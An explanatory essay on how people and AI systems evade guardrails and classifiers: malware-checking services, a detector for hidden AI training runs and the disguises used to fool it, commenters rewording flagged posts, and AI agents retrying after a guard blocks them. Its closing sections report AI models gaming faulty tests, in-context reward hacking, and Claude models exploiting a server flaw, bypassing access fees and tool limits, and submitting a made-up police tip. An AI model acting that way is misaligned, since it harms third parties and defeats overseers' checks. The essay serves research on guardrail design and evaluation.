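Malware developers still wanted to test their work against virus scanners on 27 May 2025, when Dutch, Finnish and American authorities seized AVCheck. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest services of its kind and says criminals wanted it because they could find out in advance whether a virus scanner would warn their victims. Suspects in Operation Endgame, a wider international campaign against malware services, commonly used AVCheck or a similar service.

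The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* adds that investigators made undercover purchases and seized four domains and a server. Court documents allege links between the services and known ransomware groups, which lock up an organization's files and demand payment. The seizure also covered sites that sold "crypting", a process that makes malware harder for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could have a file altered and then check whether it still triggered detection. Crypting and checking together resemble a rewrite guardrail, except that crypting is meant to change the scanner's verdict while keeping the file harmful.

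AVCheck's customers didn't get the secrecy they had paid for either. According to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*, police exploited the administrators' mistakes and seized a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details. The Dutch police also put up a fake login page to confront and warn users. In January 2026, police at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man on suspicion of running the service, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

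### How classifiers age

If malware authors keep changing their files until scanners miss them, classifiers should get worse over time. They do get worse, but partly for other reasons.

For years researchers understated the problem by mixing files of all dates and splitting them at random into training and test sets. A classifier could then learn from malware newer than the malware it was tested on, which is impossible in real use. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues corrected this in *TESSERACT* (2019), using about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, roughly a tenth of them malware. They trained three published classifiers on the first year's apps and tested them on each month of the next two years.

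They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of flagged apps that really are malware:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. One that is correct for 90% of the apps it flags but catches only 43% of the malware scores 0.58. Published scores for Android malware had reached 0.99, but over the two later years the three classifiers averaged about 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64. Part of the gap comes from the passage of time, and part from testing with a realistic share of malware, since many earlier tests had used too much.

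The newer dataset EMBER2024, which Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The training files span one year, and the test files come from the following 12 weeks. A separate "challenge" set contains more than 6,000 malicious files that antivirus products missed at first. Researchers can use it to score a classifier on the malware that matters most here, which would otherwise barely affect the score among millions of easy cases.

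Neither dataset can show how much of the decline is due to deliberate evasion. Legitimate software changes constantly, as phone makers add functions and developers adopt new code libraries, and malware authors use the same phones and libraries. A classifier trained in 2014 may misclassify an app from 2016 because its training data included nothing similar. Evasion can't explain why it wrongly flags a new harmless app, since the developer had nothing to hide, but either evasion or ordinary software change could explain why it misses new malware. Even the challenge files may include some that products missed because they were unfamiliar, not because their authors had disguised them.

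Separating the two requires an experiment in which someone disguises one set of programs on purpose and leaves another alone.

### A contest with both sides on record

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a similar experiment on a different detection problem. Some proposals for governing AI would require developers to report or limit large training runs. Enforcing such a rule requires telling whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, such as running a finished one. Rahman and Tajdari built a detector that reads nine measurements from the chip once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It has no access to the model or the data. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the detector on the disguised runs.

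Before the contest, the detector was 97.6% accurate on kinds of ordinary work that weren't in its training data. In the first round, it caught between 6% and 96% of disguised training, depending on the disguise. Most of that fall must come from the disguises, because unfamiliar work alone had caused few errors. Detectors with narrow training data could still fail when nobody was trying to fool them. Those trained on a single consumer graphics card were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. Training on a range of chips largely removed this problem.

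The table shows the share of disguised training that the detector caught in each round. For the last column, Rahman and Tajdari retrained the detector without one family of disguises, then tested it on that family.

| Round | Before retraining | After retraining, disguises it had seen | After retraining, disguises left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
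| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, evader sees inside the detector | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The best-known result, 94% evasion, is the same finding as the 6% detection rate in round 5. It applies only to the most successful disguise of that round, and the detector caught another disguise every time. In round 5 the evader also had full knowledge of how the current detector worked, an unusual advantage that Rahman and Tajdari compare to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its detector. The evader had done just as well in round 1 without that knowledge, but the detector had not yet been trained on disguises. Four rounds of retraining had made the detector much harder to fool, and full knowledge of how it worked cancelled most of that gain for at least one disguise.

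The 43–87% range comes from only two families of disguise, one with an average detection rate of 42.6% over three versions and the other with 87.4% over eight. When Rahman and Tajdari left one family out of the training data, the detector could still learn from the other, which had been designed with the same inside knowledge. They had also added new measurements to the detector in response to round 5, so the disguises they left out had probably still influenced its design.

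More importantly, the contest stopped after the detector's turn. The evader had built the round 5 disguises to beat the round 4 detector and never got to study the retrained one. The 43–87% therefore measures how well old disguises work against a new detector, and an evader who could inspect the new detector might do better. Rahman and Tajdari say more rounds are needed to find out whether someone with inside access can always win.

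The detector did well against evaders without that access. It caught an average of 95.2% of disguised training from families left out of its own training data. It did best when the work ran on several chips at once, catching at least 99.6%. That case is the closest to the large training runs that regulators care about, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips, and the experiment didn't test the several-chip case against an evader who knew how the detector worked.

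### Making verdicts less useful

Defenders can try to delay the scanner's verdicts. With 100,000 scans a month and instant results, a malware author can revise a file thousands of times, basing each version on the last result. If every verdict took a day, the author could make only about 30 successive versions a month, but could still submit many variants at once. The hospital technician would also have to wait a day to learn whether an attachment was dangerous. And antivirus software on a victim's computer has to act immediately, so anyone with a copy can get a quick verdict. Counter-antivirus services ran on ordinary antivirus products, which is why the Dutch police worked with antivirus companies on the AVCheck case.

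A shared scanner could also give coarser verdicts, such as reporting that 20 of 60 products flagged a file without naming them. An author then wouldn't know which product to work on next, but could still see whether the total falls. Even if the scanner answered only yes or no, ten answers would be enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. Coarser verdicts raise the number of attempts an author needs, but at Scan4You's prices extra attempts cost almost nothing.

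Trend Micro's experience with Scan4You suggests a better way for defenders to use these checks. Trend Micro let the checks of web addresses continue and learned from them what Scan4You's customers were about to do. This works only while the customers don't know that the defender can see their checks.

Retraining makes old verdicts less useful, because a file that passed last week may not pass today. The contest shows how large this effect can be on disguises the defender has seen, and the security company Sangfor retrains its guard within a day for the same reason. But the defender needs examples to train on, and can't get them for a disguise that nobody has reported. Scan4You's customers were paying to delay the point at which defenders got those examples.

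The defender can also rely on evidence that is hard to change. Malware authors may lose nothing by altering a file's bytes, but ransomware that stops encrypting files no longer earns money. Training a model also leaves evidence that is hard to change, because it takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model on the same amount of text, and the chip has to draw power to do it. An evader can spread this work out, but a chip that spends only a tenth of its time on training needs ten times as long to finish.

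Some disguises also left traces outside the chip's own readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared those readings with a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts, but under several disguises it drew 180 to 230. The main processor was using the extra power, so it didn't appear in the chip's readings. An evader would have had to make both sets of readings look ordinary at once.

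All of this assumes that the measurements are genuine. Someone who owns the hardware and controls its software could send the detector false readings, and retraining the detector would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only for chips that protect and digitally sign their own readings.

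## People who are asked to reword a post or shown a reworded request

Scan4You's customers mostly wanted to get a file past the scanners. People who post comments online are a more mixed group. Some lose their temper and soon regret it, some have never read the site's rules, and some mean what they wrote. When a website warns them that a draft looks offensive, they use the same information in different ways.

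Several large platforms, including Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, have introduced warnings that ask writers to reconsider a draft before posting if a classifier scores it too high. This is not quite a rewrite guardrail, because the writer does the editing, but the writer sees the classifier's result and can then revise the draft. Researchers can compare the two versions, which nobody could do with spam.

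### What OpenWeb's commenters did

OpenWeb runs comment sections for news publishers. In May 2020 it began testing warnings on sites including AOL, Salon, Newsweek and Sky Sports. The experiment covered about 400,000 comments by 50,000 users. OpenWeb scored comments partly with Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Users who received a warning could edit the comment or post it anyway and risk rejection, while a control group received no warnings.

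In *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, a post on OpenWeb's website, Simon reports that 34% of people who were warned edited their comment, 36% posted it unchanged and 12% gave up. The other 18% tried posting it again, either after refreshing the page or as a reply to another comment.

Of the edited comments, 54% became "immediately permissible", meaning that OpenWeb's software either published them or sent them to a human moderator instead of rejecting them automatically. Moderators might still have rejected some of them.

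OpenWeb's staff also compared hundreds of edited comments with the originals. According to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020), 45% of those who edited removed or replaced the toxic element and 8% rewrote the whole comment. The Jakarta Post's *Can artificial intelligence encourage good behavior among internet users* (2020), a news agency report, adds that 25.8% of "users" tried to fool the software, for example with deliberate misspellings, but doesn't specify which users. It also reports that close to 30% deleted offensive text. The two figures can't both be shares of everyone warned, because only 34% edited at all. If 25.8% is a share of the edits, about 9% of the people warned disguised their wording and about 18% made a real change. Most of the remaining editors changed the wrong part of the comment or used the edit to complain about the warning.

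Some of the real changes were small. In one of Simon's examples, a commenter replaced "crap" with "stuff". In another, a commenter deleted an insulting abbreviation but still called Barack Obama a liar. In the example of a complete rewrite, the commenter replaced a string of insults with a prediction that the target would go to hell.

OpenWeb measured the wider effect by the share of comments approved, which was 2–4% higher in the warned group than in the control group. But approval depends heavily on the same moderation system that issues the warnings, so users who disguised their comments well enough to get past it would also raise the approval rate. OpenWeb also sells this system to publishers, so it had an interest in a good result.

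By January 2021 OpenWeb had extended the warnings to 41 publishers, and 1.9 million comments received one that month. Lang reports in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”* that 58% of edits were now permissible. At the original publishers, the share of people who edited and the share of comments that got published had risen since May 2020, which Lang attributes to users learning over time. They may have been learning to be civil or just what the software accepts. Lang acknowledges that interpreting the results properly would require assessing what users intended.

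### The Twitter experiment

Twitter ran a larger and better documented test in 2021. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, describe it in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022). The test enrolled 219,052 users over six weeks. Users entered it when they wrote a reply that Twitter's classifier scored as offensive, and Twitter then randomly assigned them to receive warnings or not. The warning showed users their draft and let them edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Nobody received more than two warnings a day.

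Users in the warned group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies during the experiment, compared with 6.20 in the control group, a reduction of 6.4%. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the warnings apparently didn't drive people away from conversations.

The table compares responses to the warnings on OpenWeb and Twitter. OpenWeb's figures are shares of users, and Twitter's are shares of drafts that triggered a warning.

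| Response to the warning | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 | Twitter, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the post | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Posted it unchanged | 36% | 30% | 69% |
| Gave up | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| Posted it again another way | 18% | 16% | not reported |

Twitter's users were about twice as likely as OpenWeb's to post the original. They also risked less by doing so, since Twitter sent the reply if they insisted, whereas OpenWeb's software might reject the comment.

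Katsaros and colleagues then compared 100 edited replies with the original drafts. Writers had removed profanity or another attack in 37 replies, obscured a profanity in 18, for example with asterisks, and abbreviated one in 9. They had swapped one attack for an equally offensive one in another 9, made no meaningful change in 23, and added an attack in 3. The three researchers coded the same replies independently, and their agreement was substantial.

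Of the 100 edits, 27 disguised a profanity, close to OpenWeb's 25.8%. Twitter would have posted the original replies anyway, so the disguise gained the writers nothing. Some may have assumed that Twitter would penalize them, and others may have thought asterisks made the reply more polite. Katsaros and colleagues judged these edits to be as offensive as the originals. That is reasonable if the harm is the insult, but asterisks reduce the harm a little if it comes from seeing a swear word.

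### How much of the fall was disguise?

A weakness of the 6.4% figure is that the same classifier triggered the warnings and counted the offensive replies. If it missed an insult disguised with asterisks, that reply would count as a success.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, disguised replies could account for up to 29% of the measured fall in offensive replies. The warned group sent about 43,800 fewer offensive replies, a difference of 0.40 per user. That group wrote 212,848 drafts that triggered a warning and edited about 46,800 of them. If 27% of the edits were disguises, as in the coded sample, users sent about 12,600 disguised replies. Even if the classifier missed every one, the real reduction would still be about 4.6%. Counting the replies that swapped one attack for another would raise the possible error to just under 40% of the fall.

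This estimate rests on 100 edits, all from the first week. But it fits the other evidence, since users also cancelled about 19,200 drafts, and a cancelled reply can't contain a disguised insult. (Some people may have written a new one instead, as OpenWeb's commenters did.)

Human raters provided a more independent check. Before the experiment, Twitter had people judge 1,929 replies that would have triggered a warning, and most raters considered 95% of them toxic. Afterwards, raters judged 1,113 edited replies without seeing the originals, and considered 34% of them inoffensive, compared with 5% of the earlier, unedited sample. Part of that gap may have existed before the editing, because people who agree to edit may write milder drafts than people who refuse. Users edited only 22% of the drafts, so about 7% of warnings led to an edited reply that most raters found inoffensive.

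Warned users also wrote fewer offensive drafts later on. The number who wrote a second draft that triggered the classifier was 4.3% lower than in the control group, and the number who wrote a fifth was 12.9% lower. (The paper's discussion section gives the last figure as 20%, but its counts of 8,232 warned users and 9,450 control users give 12.9%.) Katsaros and colleagues conclude that the warning influenced behaviour beyond the moment it appeared. It probably did, but they measured this with the same classifier, which would miss an offensive draft from someone who had learned that asterisks avoid a warning and might now use them from the start.

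Replies from people outside the experiment are better evidence of a real change. Of their replies to posts that had triggered a warning, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of replies to equivalent posts in the control group. These people had not been warned about their own replies, so they had no particular reason to disguise anything. The difference is small, though, and the statistical evidence for it is only moderately strong (p = 0.02).

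Raters and classifiers may also disagree with the people who read the posts. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. When Perspective scored a comment as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Some people who receive a warning have therefore written nothing that most readers would mind, and rewording it does not make anyone safer. Instagram's comment warning flagged only 27% of the comments that most participants found toxic.

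### Repeated warnings and single retries

Twitter users cancelled 11% of their replies after a first warning. With each later warning, they cancelled a smaller share and became more likely to send the original reply.

Katsaros and colleagues grouped users by the total number of warnings they received. Each group responded to its first warning in roughly the same way, including people who went on to receive five or more, and then responded less as the warnings continued. This suggests that the same people were changing their behaviour, rather than that people who receive five warnings are more determined to be rude than people who receive one. They attribute the decline partly to the novelty wearing off and recommend varying the wording and design of warnings. Users may also have noticed that nothing happened when they ignored one.

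At OpenWeb's original publishers, by contrast, the share of people who ignored warnings fell over time. People who ignored a warning could lose their comment, which probably kept the warnings relevant.

That also gives people a reason to find a wording that passes. OpenWeb lets people reconsider each comment only once, to deter them from gaming the system. The Coral Project, which develops commenting software for newsrooms, has the same rule for the same reason. If Coral's system still rates the second version as toxic, a human moderator decides whether to publish it.

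A limit of one retry prevents the long trial and error that Scan4You allowed, because a commenter can test only one guess about what caused a warning. But the limit applies to each comment, and a determined person can write more comments. The 18% of OpenWeb's users who posted again after a warning had already found a way around the limit, though Simon's figures don't show how many of them succeeded. OpenWeb also lets publishers suspend people who repeatedly try to post a rejected comment.

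Having a person review the second version is expensive, but it matters more than the number of retries because human readers can usually recognize a spelling that gets past a classifier.

### Reddit's moderators as an independent check

An experiment on Reddit tested much more specific advice, with human moderators then judging the posts. Each of Reddit's thousands of communities has its own volunteer moderators and rules. A feature called Post Guidance lets moderators turn a rule into a simple text pattern that the software checks while someone is writing. In the community AskReddit, for instance, every title must end with a question mark. If a draft breaks a rule, the software can explain the problem and block the post until the writer fixes it.

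*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 communities to write with or without the feature and followed each person for 28 days. Two of the researchers worked at Reddit during the study. The two groups were almost exactly the same size, so their totals are comparable.

| Posts | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
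| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 |

With guidance, people submitted fewer posts, but the total number that survived moderation rose. Removals fell from about 30,200 to about 22,000. Nearly 7,000 of that drop came from people submitting less, and only about 1,260 from more posts surviving. Guidance mainly led people to give up on posts, many of which moderators would presumably have removed.

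AutoModerator, Reddit's older tool for removing posts automatically, removed 34.9% fewer posts by people who had guidance. This is weak evidence of improvement, because communities often used similar patterns in both tools, and a post changed to pass one would tend to pass the other. Removals by human moderators are a better measure, and they rose by 2.7%, which was not a significant change.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that guidance could stop some people from posting things that broke the rules while helping others get past AutoModerator, and that these effects were cancelling out. Among people who had submitted a post, moderators removed 17.7% more from the group with guidance, which the researchers took as a sign that both effects were present.

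People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, while removals by moderators rose by 2.7%. Moderator removals per submitted post therefore rose by about 18%, which could happen even if nobody learned to evade anything. Guidance may have discouraged mainly the posts that AutoModerator would have caught, leaving moderators with the posts that no simple pattern could detect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this comparison may be biased because guidance affected who submitted a post.

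However, in communities that had relied heavily on AutoModerator before the experiment, Post Guidance led to relatively more removals by human moderators than elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that moving rules from AutoModerator into Post Guidance let people acting in bad faith see which words to avoid. They recommend keeping rules against spam in AutoModerator, where the writer doesn't see them, and using Post Guidance for people who want to follow the rules.

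Other users reported the guided group's posts 9.4% less often and gave them 36.1% more upvotes. These users took no part in the checking, so their reactions are good evidence that many posts actually improved. But most of the rules concerned a community's format or topic, and problems of that kind, such as a missing question mark, are much easier to correct than a wish to insult someone.

### When software rewords the request

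In these experiments people reworded their own posts, but some AI products reword the user's request for them. DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023, used a language model to rewrite each request before producing a picture. OpenAI wrote in its developer documentation that it did this for safety and to add detail, because detailed descriptions generally produce better pictures. According to OpenAI's safety report on DALL-E 3, the rewriting removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. Developers couldn't turn the rewriting off, but the service returned the new wording with the picture, in a field called "revised_prompt".

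This gave developers more information than Twitter gave its users. A Twitter warning showed people only their own draft and left them to guess what was wrong with it, whereas a revised prompt showed a wording that the system accepted. If someone asks for a picture of a named politician and the revised prompt describes an unnamed man in a suit, the name was probably the problem. But DALL-E 3 also added harmless details such as lighting and scenery, so users couldn't always tell which changes were for safety. OpenAI evidently didn't treat the rewriting as a secret, since its documentation suggested an instruction for keeping the result closer to the original request.

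The evidence about what users did with this information is mostly anecdotal. Developers complained on OpenAI's forum that the rewriting changed their pictures in unwanted ways, and they exchanged tips for limiting it. These posts show that people read the revised prompts and adapted to them, but not how many were trying to get unsafe pictures. Measuring that would take an experiment like Twitter's, in which only some users see the revised prompt and human raters judge the pictures both groups ask for next.

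Other systems leave the request as it is but send it to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering. Later that month, users who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Many complained on social media that OpenAI was overriding their choice without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

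Users can therefore tell when they have been rerouted, either by asking or by noticing a change in style. Some users compared which messages caused a switch of models. This evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't show whether people in distress began to hide it to keep the model they preferred. That would be a serious form of evasion, because the people who succeeded would themselves lose the protection.

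Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Someone whose request is sent there gets a less capable answer, and so has a practical reason to reword it, whether the request was dangerous or flagged by mistake. OpenAI presented its switch as better care for the user, who might come to agree and then have less reason to reword.

### Whether to explain

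A platform could avoid teaching people about its guardrail by not telling them when it intervenes, but the evidence suggests that it would then lose most of the chance to improve their behaviour.

The best comparison comes from Facebook, where a classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from most readers without telling the commenter. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the commenter. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used a dataset of 412 million comments to compare those just above each threshold with those just below it. These comments are nearly identical, so later differences between the commenters should come from Facebook's action.

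Among people with no recent violations, deleting a comment and warning its author led to 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments per person over the next week, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 among similar people just below the deletion threshold. This effect lasted at least four weeks. People also commented less, but that effect faded sooner. Silently hiding comments had no detectable effect on later violations.

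Facebook's own systems counted those violations, so authors who learned to disguise their threats would appear to have reformed. But in threads of up to 20 comments, deletion also reduced violations by other participants. Disguise is a harder explanation to support there, because these participants received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had deleted anything, so they had learned nothing about the guard. They probably committed fewer violations because they had one less provocation to answer.

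Deletion and warning came together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, argue that the information matters. They ran two randomized trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. The stronger filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but the people whose feeds were filtered wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. However, the trials randomized whose feed was filtered, not whose posts Nextdoor hid, so they can't show how people respond when a platform hides their posts. The Facebook result is better evidence on that question.

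Katsaros and colleagues cite two related studies from 2019. In a study of Reddit by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Tyler and others found a similar benefit from teaching people the rules in the week after a removal.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million explanations that Reddit's moderators and bots gave between 2021 and 2025. Longer explanations were associated with a higher rate of further removals for harmful or illegal content, but length made much less difference for account problems, such as an account being too new. Reasoned explanations worked best for formatting violations, where the rules are clear and mistakes can be corrected. Moderators may write more when they expect trouble, so length may not have caused the further removals. Harmful content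 made up only about 1% of the cases, and account problems made up half.

Nearly all of this research has trouble distinguishing compliance from successful evasion. Zhou and colleagues, for example, count people as compliant if they keep posting and moderators seldom remove their posts again, but this would also be true of people who had learned to evade moderation. They say it remains unclear whether explanations lead people to accept the rules or to get around them. The edits on Twitter and OpenWeb are valuable because researchers could read them and see both compliance and evasion.

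Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content that users provide, to tell users why their content was removed or demoted for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. This statement of reasons must be clear and specific, and must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term concerned, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. Facebook's silent hiding, if it was based on the platform's terms, is the kind of restriction the Article covers. The Article does not appear to require a statement of reasons for a warning before posting, because the warning restricts nothing as long as the user can ignore it.

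The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe this as content that people spread by manipulating a service, for example with bots or fake accounts. The exception fits the history of spam, where dishonest senders could exploit complaint reports. A spammer already knows the message is unwanted and can apply whatever a statement of reasons reveals to thousands of copies.

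The exception doesn't cover someone who insults strangers for no profit, or a harasser with a single account. These people are entitled to reasons even if they will use them to evade detection. But the Article only requires a service to explain its decision, not to supply a wording that would pass. A service can tell a user that a comment broke the rule against threats, and how to appeal, without revealing the classifier's score or the words that raised it. Post Guidance went further by telling writers exactly which pattern to satisfy, and DALL-E 3's revised prompts did so by giving them an acceptable text.

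## Agents that retry after a guard has stopped them

When a guard blocks an agent's action, the agent can remove the problem, disguise it or give up, much like a commenter whose draft a website has flagged. But the agent can try again within seconds, and the guard often gives it a written reason for the block.

As with Guardrails AI's "reask" setting, the guard's reason changes only the agent's context, meaning all the text and images it has been given so far, and not its weights. At the start of a task, the context contains the user's instruction, u, and the state of the screen, s. The agent's first proposal, a₁, comes from the probabilities

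p(a | u, s)

If the guard blocks a₁ and gives a reason, r₁, the software can add both to the context. The second proposal then comes from

p(a | u, s, a₁, r₁)

A guard's verdict doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make an action that was the most likely choice very unlikely. The effect can last as long as the verdict stays in the context, which may be for hundreds of further actions.

### One blocked action

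In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this arrangement on ordinary computer work. Every request was harmless and could be carried out safely, but the researchers had altered the computer's files or settings so that an easier way would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites. Deleting the whole history would satisfy the request but destroy records the user wanted to keep.

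Before each action, the guard receives the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the guard allows the action, the computer carries it out. Otherwise, the guard blocks it and sends the agent a short explanation, for example that a deletion would remove entries from other sites. The agent then proposes another action from the same state. If the guard rejects the original proposal and two retries, the run ends and counts as a failure.

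At the end of each run, a separate program checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it preserved the files, permissions and settings it should have left alone. Because this check is independent of the guard, any damage would still count against an agent that reworded a harmful action until the guard accepted it.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had completed the original versions of these tasks. The guard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate of the four guards Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tried. The table shows their percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

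| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without a guard | With a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Finished, but with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after two failed retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guard changed the outcome of only three tasks. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. So among the 17 tasks that had gone wrong, feedback and retries led to one clear improvement. Agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so even these three changes could be due to chance.

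The effect was probably small mainly because the guard did not detect the harm. On a separate set of 324 human-labelled actions, it was right 79.9% of the time and, going by its published scores, caught about 69% of the unsafe actions. But on the 58 actions from the altered tasks, it was right only half the time. Whether deleting a file is safe depends on what else is on the computer, and the guard had as much trouble judging this as the agent did.

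In some of the 15 remaining unsafe runs, the agent may still have evaded the guard by replacing a blocked harmful action with another version that passed. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report how each run ended, but not how many unsafe runs included a blocked proposal. Counting those runs and comparing each blocked action with its replacement would show whether agents correct their plans or only disguise them, as the comparison of edited replies did for Twitter's users.

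Retries can also get a harmful action past a guard even when the agent has learned nothing, just as repeated rewriting can get an unsafe text past a judge. If its errors are independent, a guard that misses 31% of unsafe actions would accept at least one of three unsafe proposals about 67% of the time (1 − 0.69³). The true figure would be lower if the guard tends to make the same decision about similar proposals. Allowing retries requires a more accurate guard than allowing one attempt.

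### Advice instead of a block

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) removed the block. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, reads the user's request, labels it harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If it flags a concern, the system puts the explanation in front of the request and gives both to the model, which answers under its usual rules.

GuardAdvisor can also warn about harmless requests. When a user asked for a live weather forecast for Paris, it warned that the model had no access to live data and would mislead the user by presenting old information as current. In another example, its advice steered a creative request towards a romantic story with no explicit content. An ordinary guard would have blocked the model from answering.

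Huang and colleagues compared answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the advice. On honesty, the advised answers won 68.79% of the comparisons, lost 28.03% and tied the rest. On robustness, which means coping with typing errors and other noise in a request, they won 63.11%. When the larger model GPT-4o wrote the advice, the advised answers won only 39.48% of the robustness comparisons and lost 59.08%, so poor advice can make an answer worse than no advice.

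These comparisons used harmless requests, so they don't show whether a warning makes a model's answers to dangerous requests safer. GuardAdvisor correctly identified 85.95% of harmful requests and 95.08% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a guard from Meta, correctly identified 96.09% of harmful requests but only 57.08% of harmless ones. False positives matter less when a guard only gives advice than when it blocks, because the model can still answer after a mistaken warning, but missing a harmful request is about equally serious in either system.

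Advice gives a model less reason to evade the guard than a block does. OSGuard's agent can't finish its task until the guard accepts an action, whereas a model advised by GuardAdvisor can send its answer even if it ignores the advice, so the process doesn't favour answers that merely look acceptable to GuardAdvisor. But the model can also ignore a correct warning. An operator could add a second guard to check the answer, but if that guard allowed retries, the model would again have a reason to evade it.

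### Changing the answer or the approach

Pan and colleagues describe the general problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In-context reward hacking occurs when a model uses feedback in its context to exploit a faulty measure, without further training. They distinguish between refining an output and refining a policy. A model refines an output when it revises a particular piece of work, for instance by rewording an email that a filter rejected. It refines its policy when feedback changes how it goes about the task. For example, an agent refused access to a file might look for another program that can open it.

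The second kind, in which the agent tries a new approach, is harder to catch for a guard that judges one text or action at a time. Each step may look acceptable, even though the whole sequence achieves what the guard had blocked.

Later work has found that models still revise their output to satisfy bad feedback. *COBALT* (2026) draws on Pan and colleagues' account in an experiment where some of the tests for programming tasks were wrong. The models could change their own code but not the tests, so a model that had written a correct program needed to stand by it. Even the latest models often changed correct code instead. For example, if a program correctly adds 2 and 2 to get 4 but a faulty test expects 5, a model could add an exception for those two numbers. The program would then pass the test but give the wrong answer.

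This is good evidence that models respond to the content of a verdict, because they had no other reason to change a correct program. Adding faulty tests to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A guard's false positives could similarly lead an agent to abandon a safe plan for a worse one that passes.

Feedback from another model can mislead in the same way. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which one model repeatedly revised its work and another scored each version. The scores could keep rising while the real quality fell.

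A system can exploit a judge's errors even if the model never receives a verdict. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a method called best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a scoring program rates highest. As n increases, the quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. The top score usually belongs to a good answer when n is small, but as n grows it becomes more likely to belong to one that the scoring program has badly overrated.

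For example, suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that causes the scoring program to wrongly give it the top score. A set of four answers will include such an answer about 4% of the time, and a set of 100 will include one about 63% of the time. Whenever the set includes one, the system will choose it, even though the model has learned nothing while generating the answers. OSGuard's limit of three proposals reduces this effect, as does accepting the first proposal that passes instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

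### Claude's workarounds

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and tools during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

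*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the flawed server belonged to a university and that the fee was for searching a state agency's database. The form was for sending tips to a police department, and Claude entered a made-up tip. The police case has little to do with retrying, since the form was open to anyone and Claude should have left it alone.

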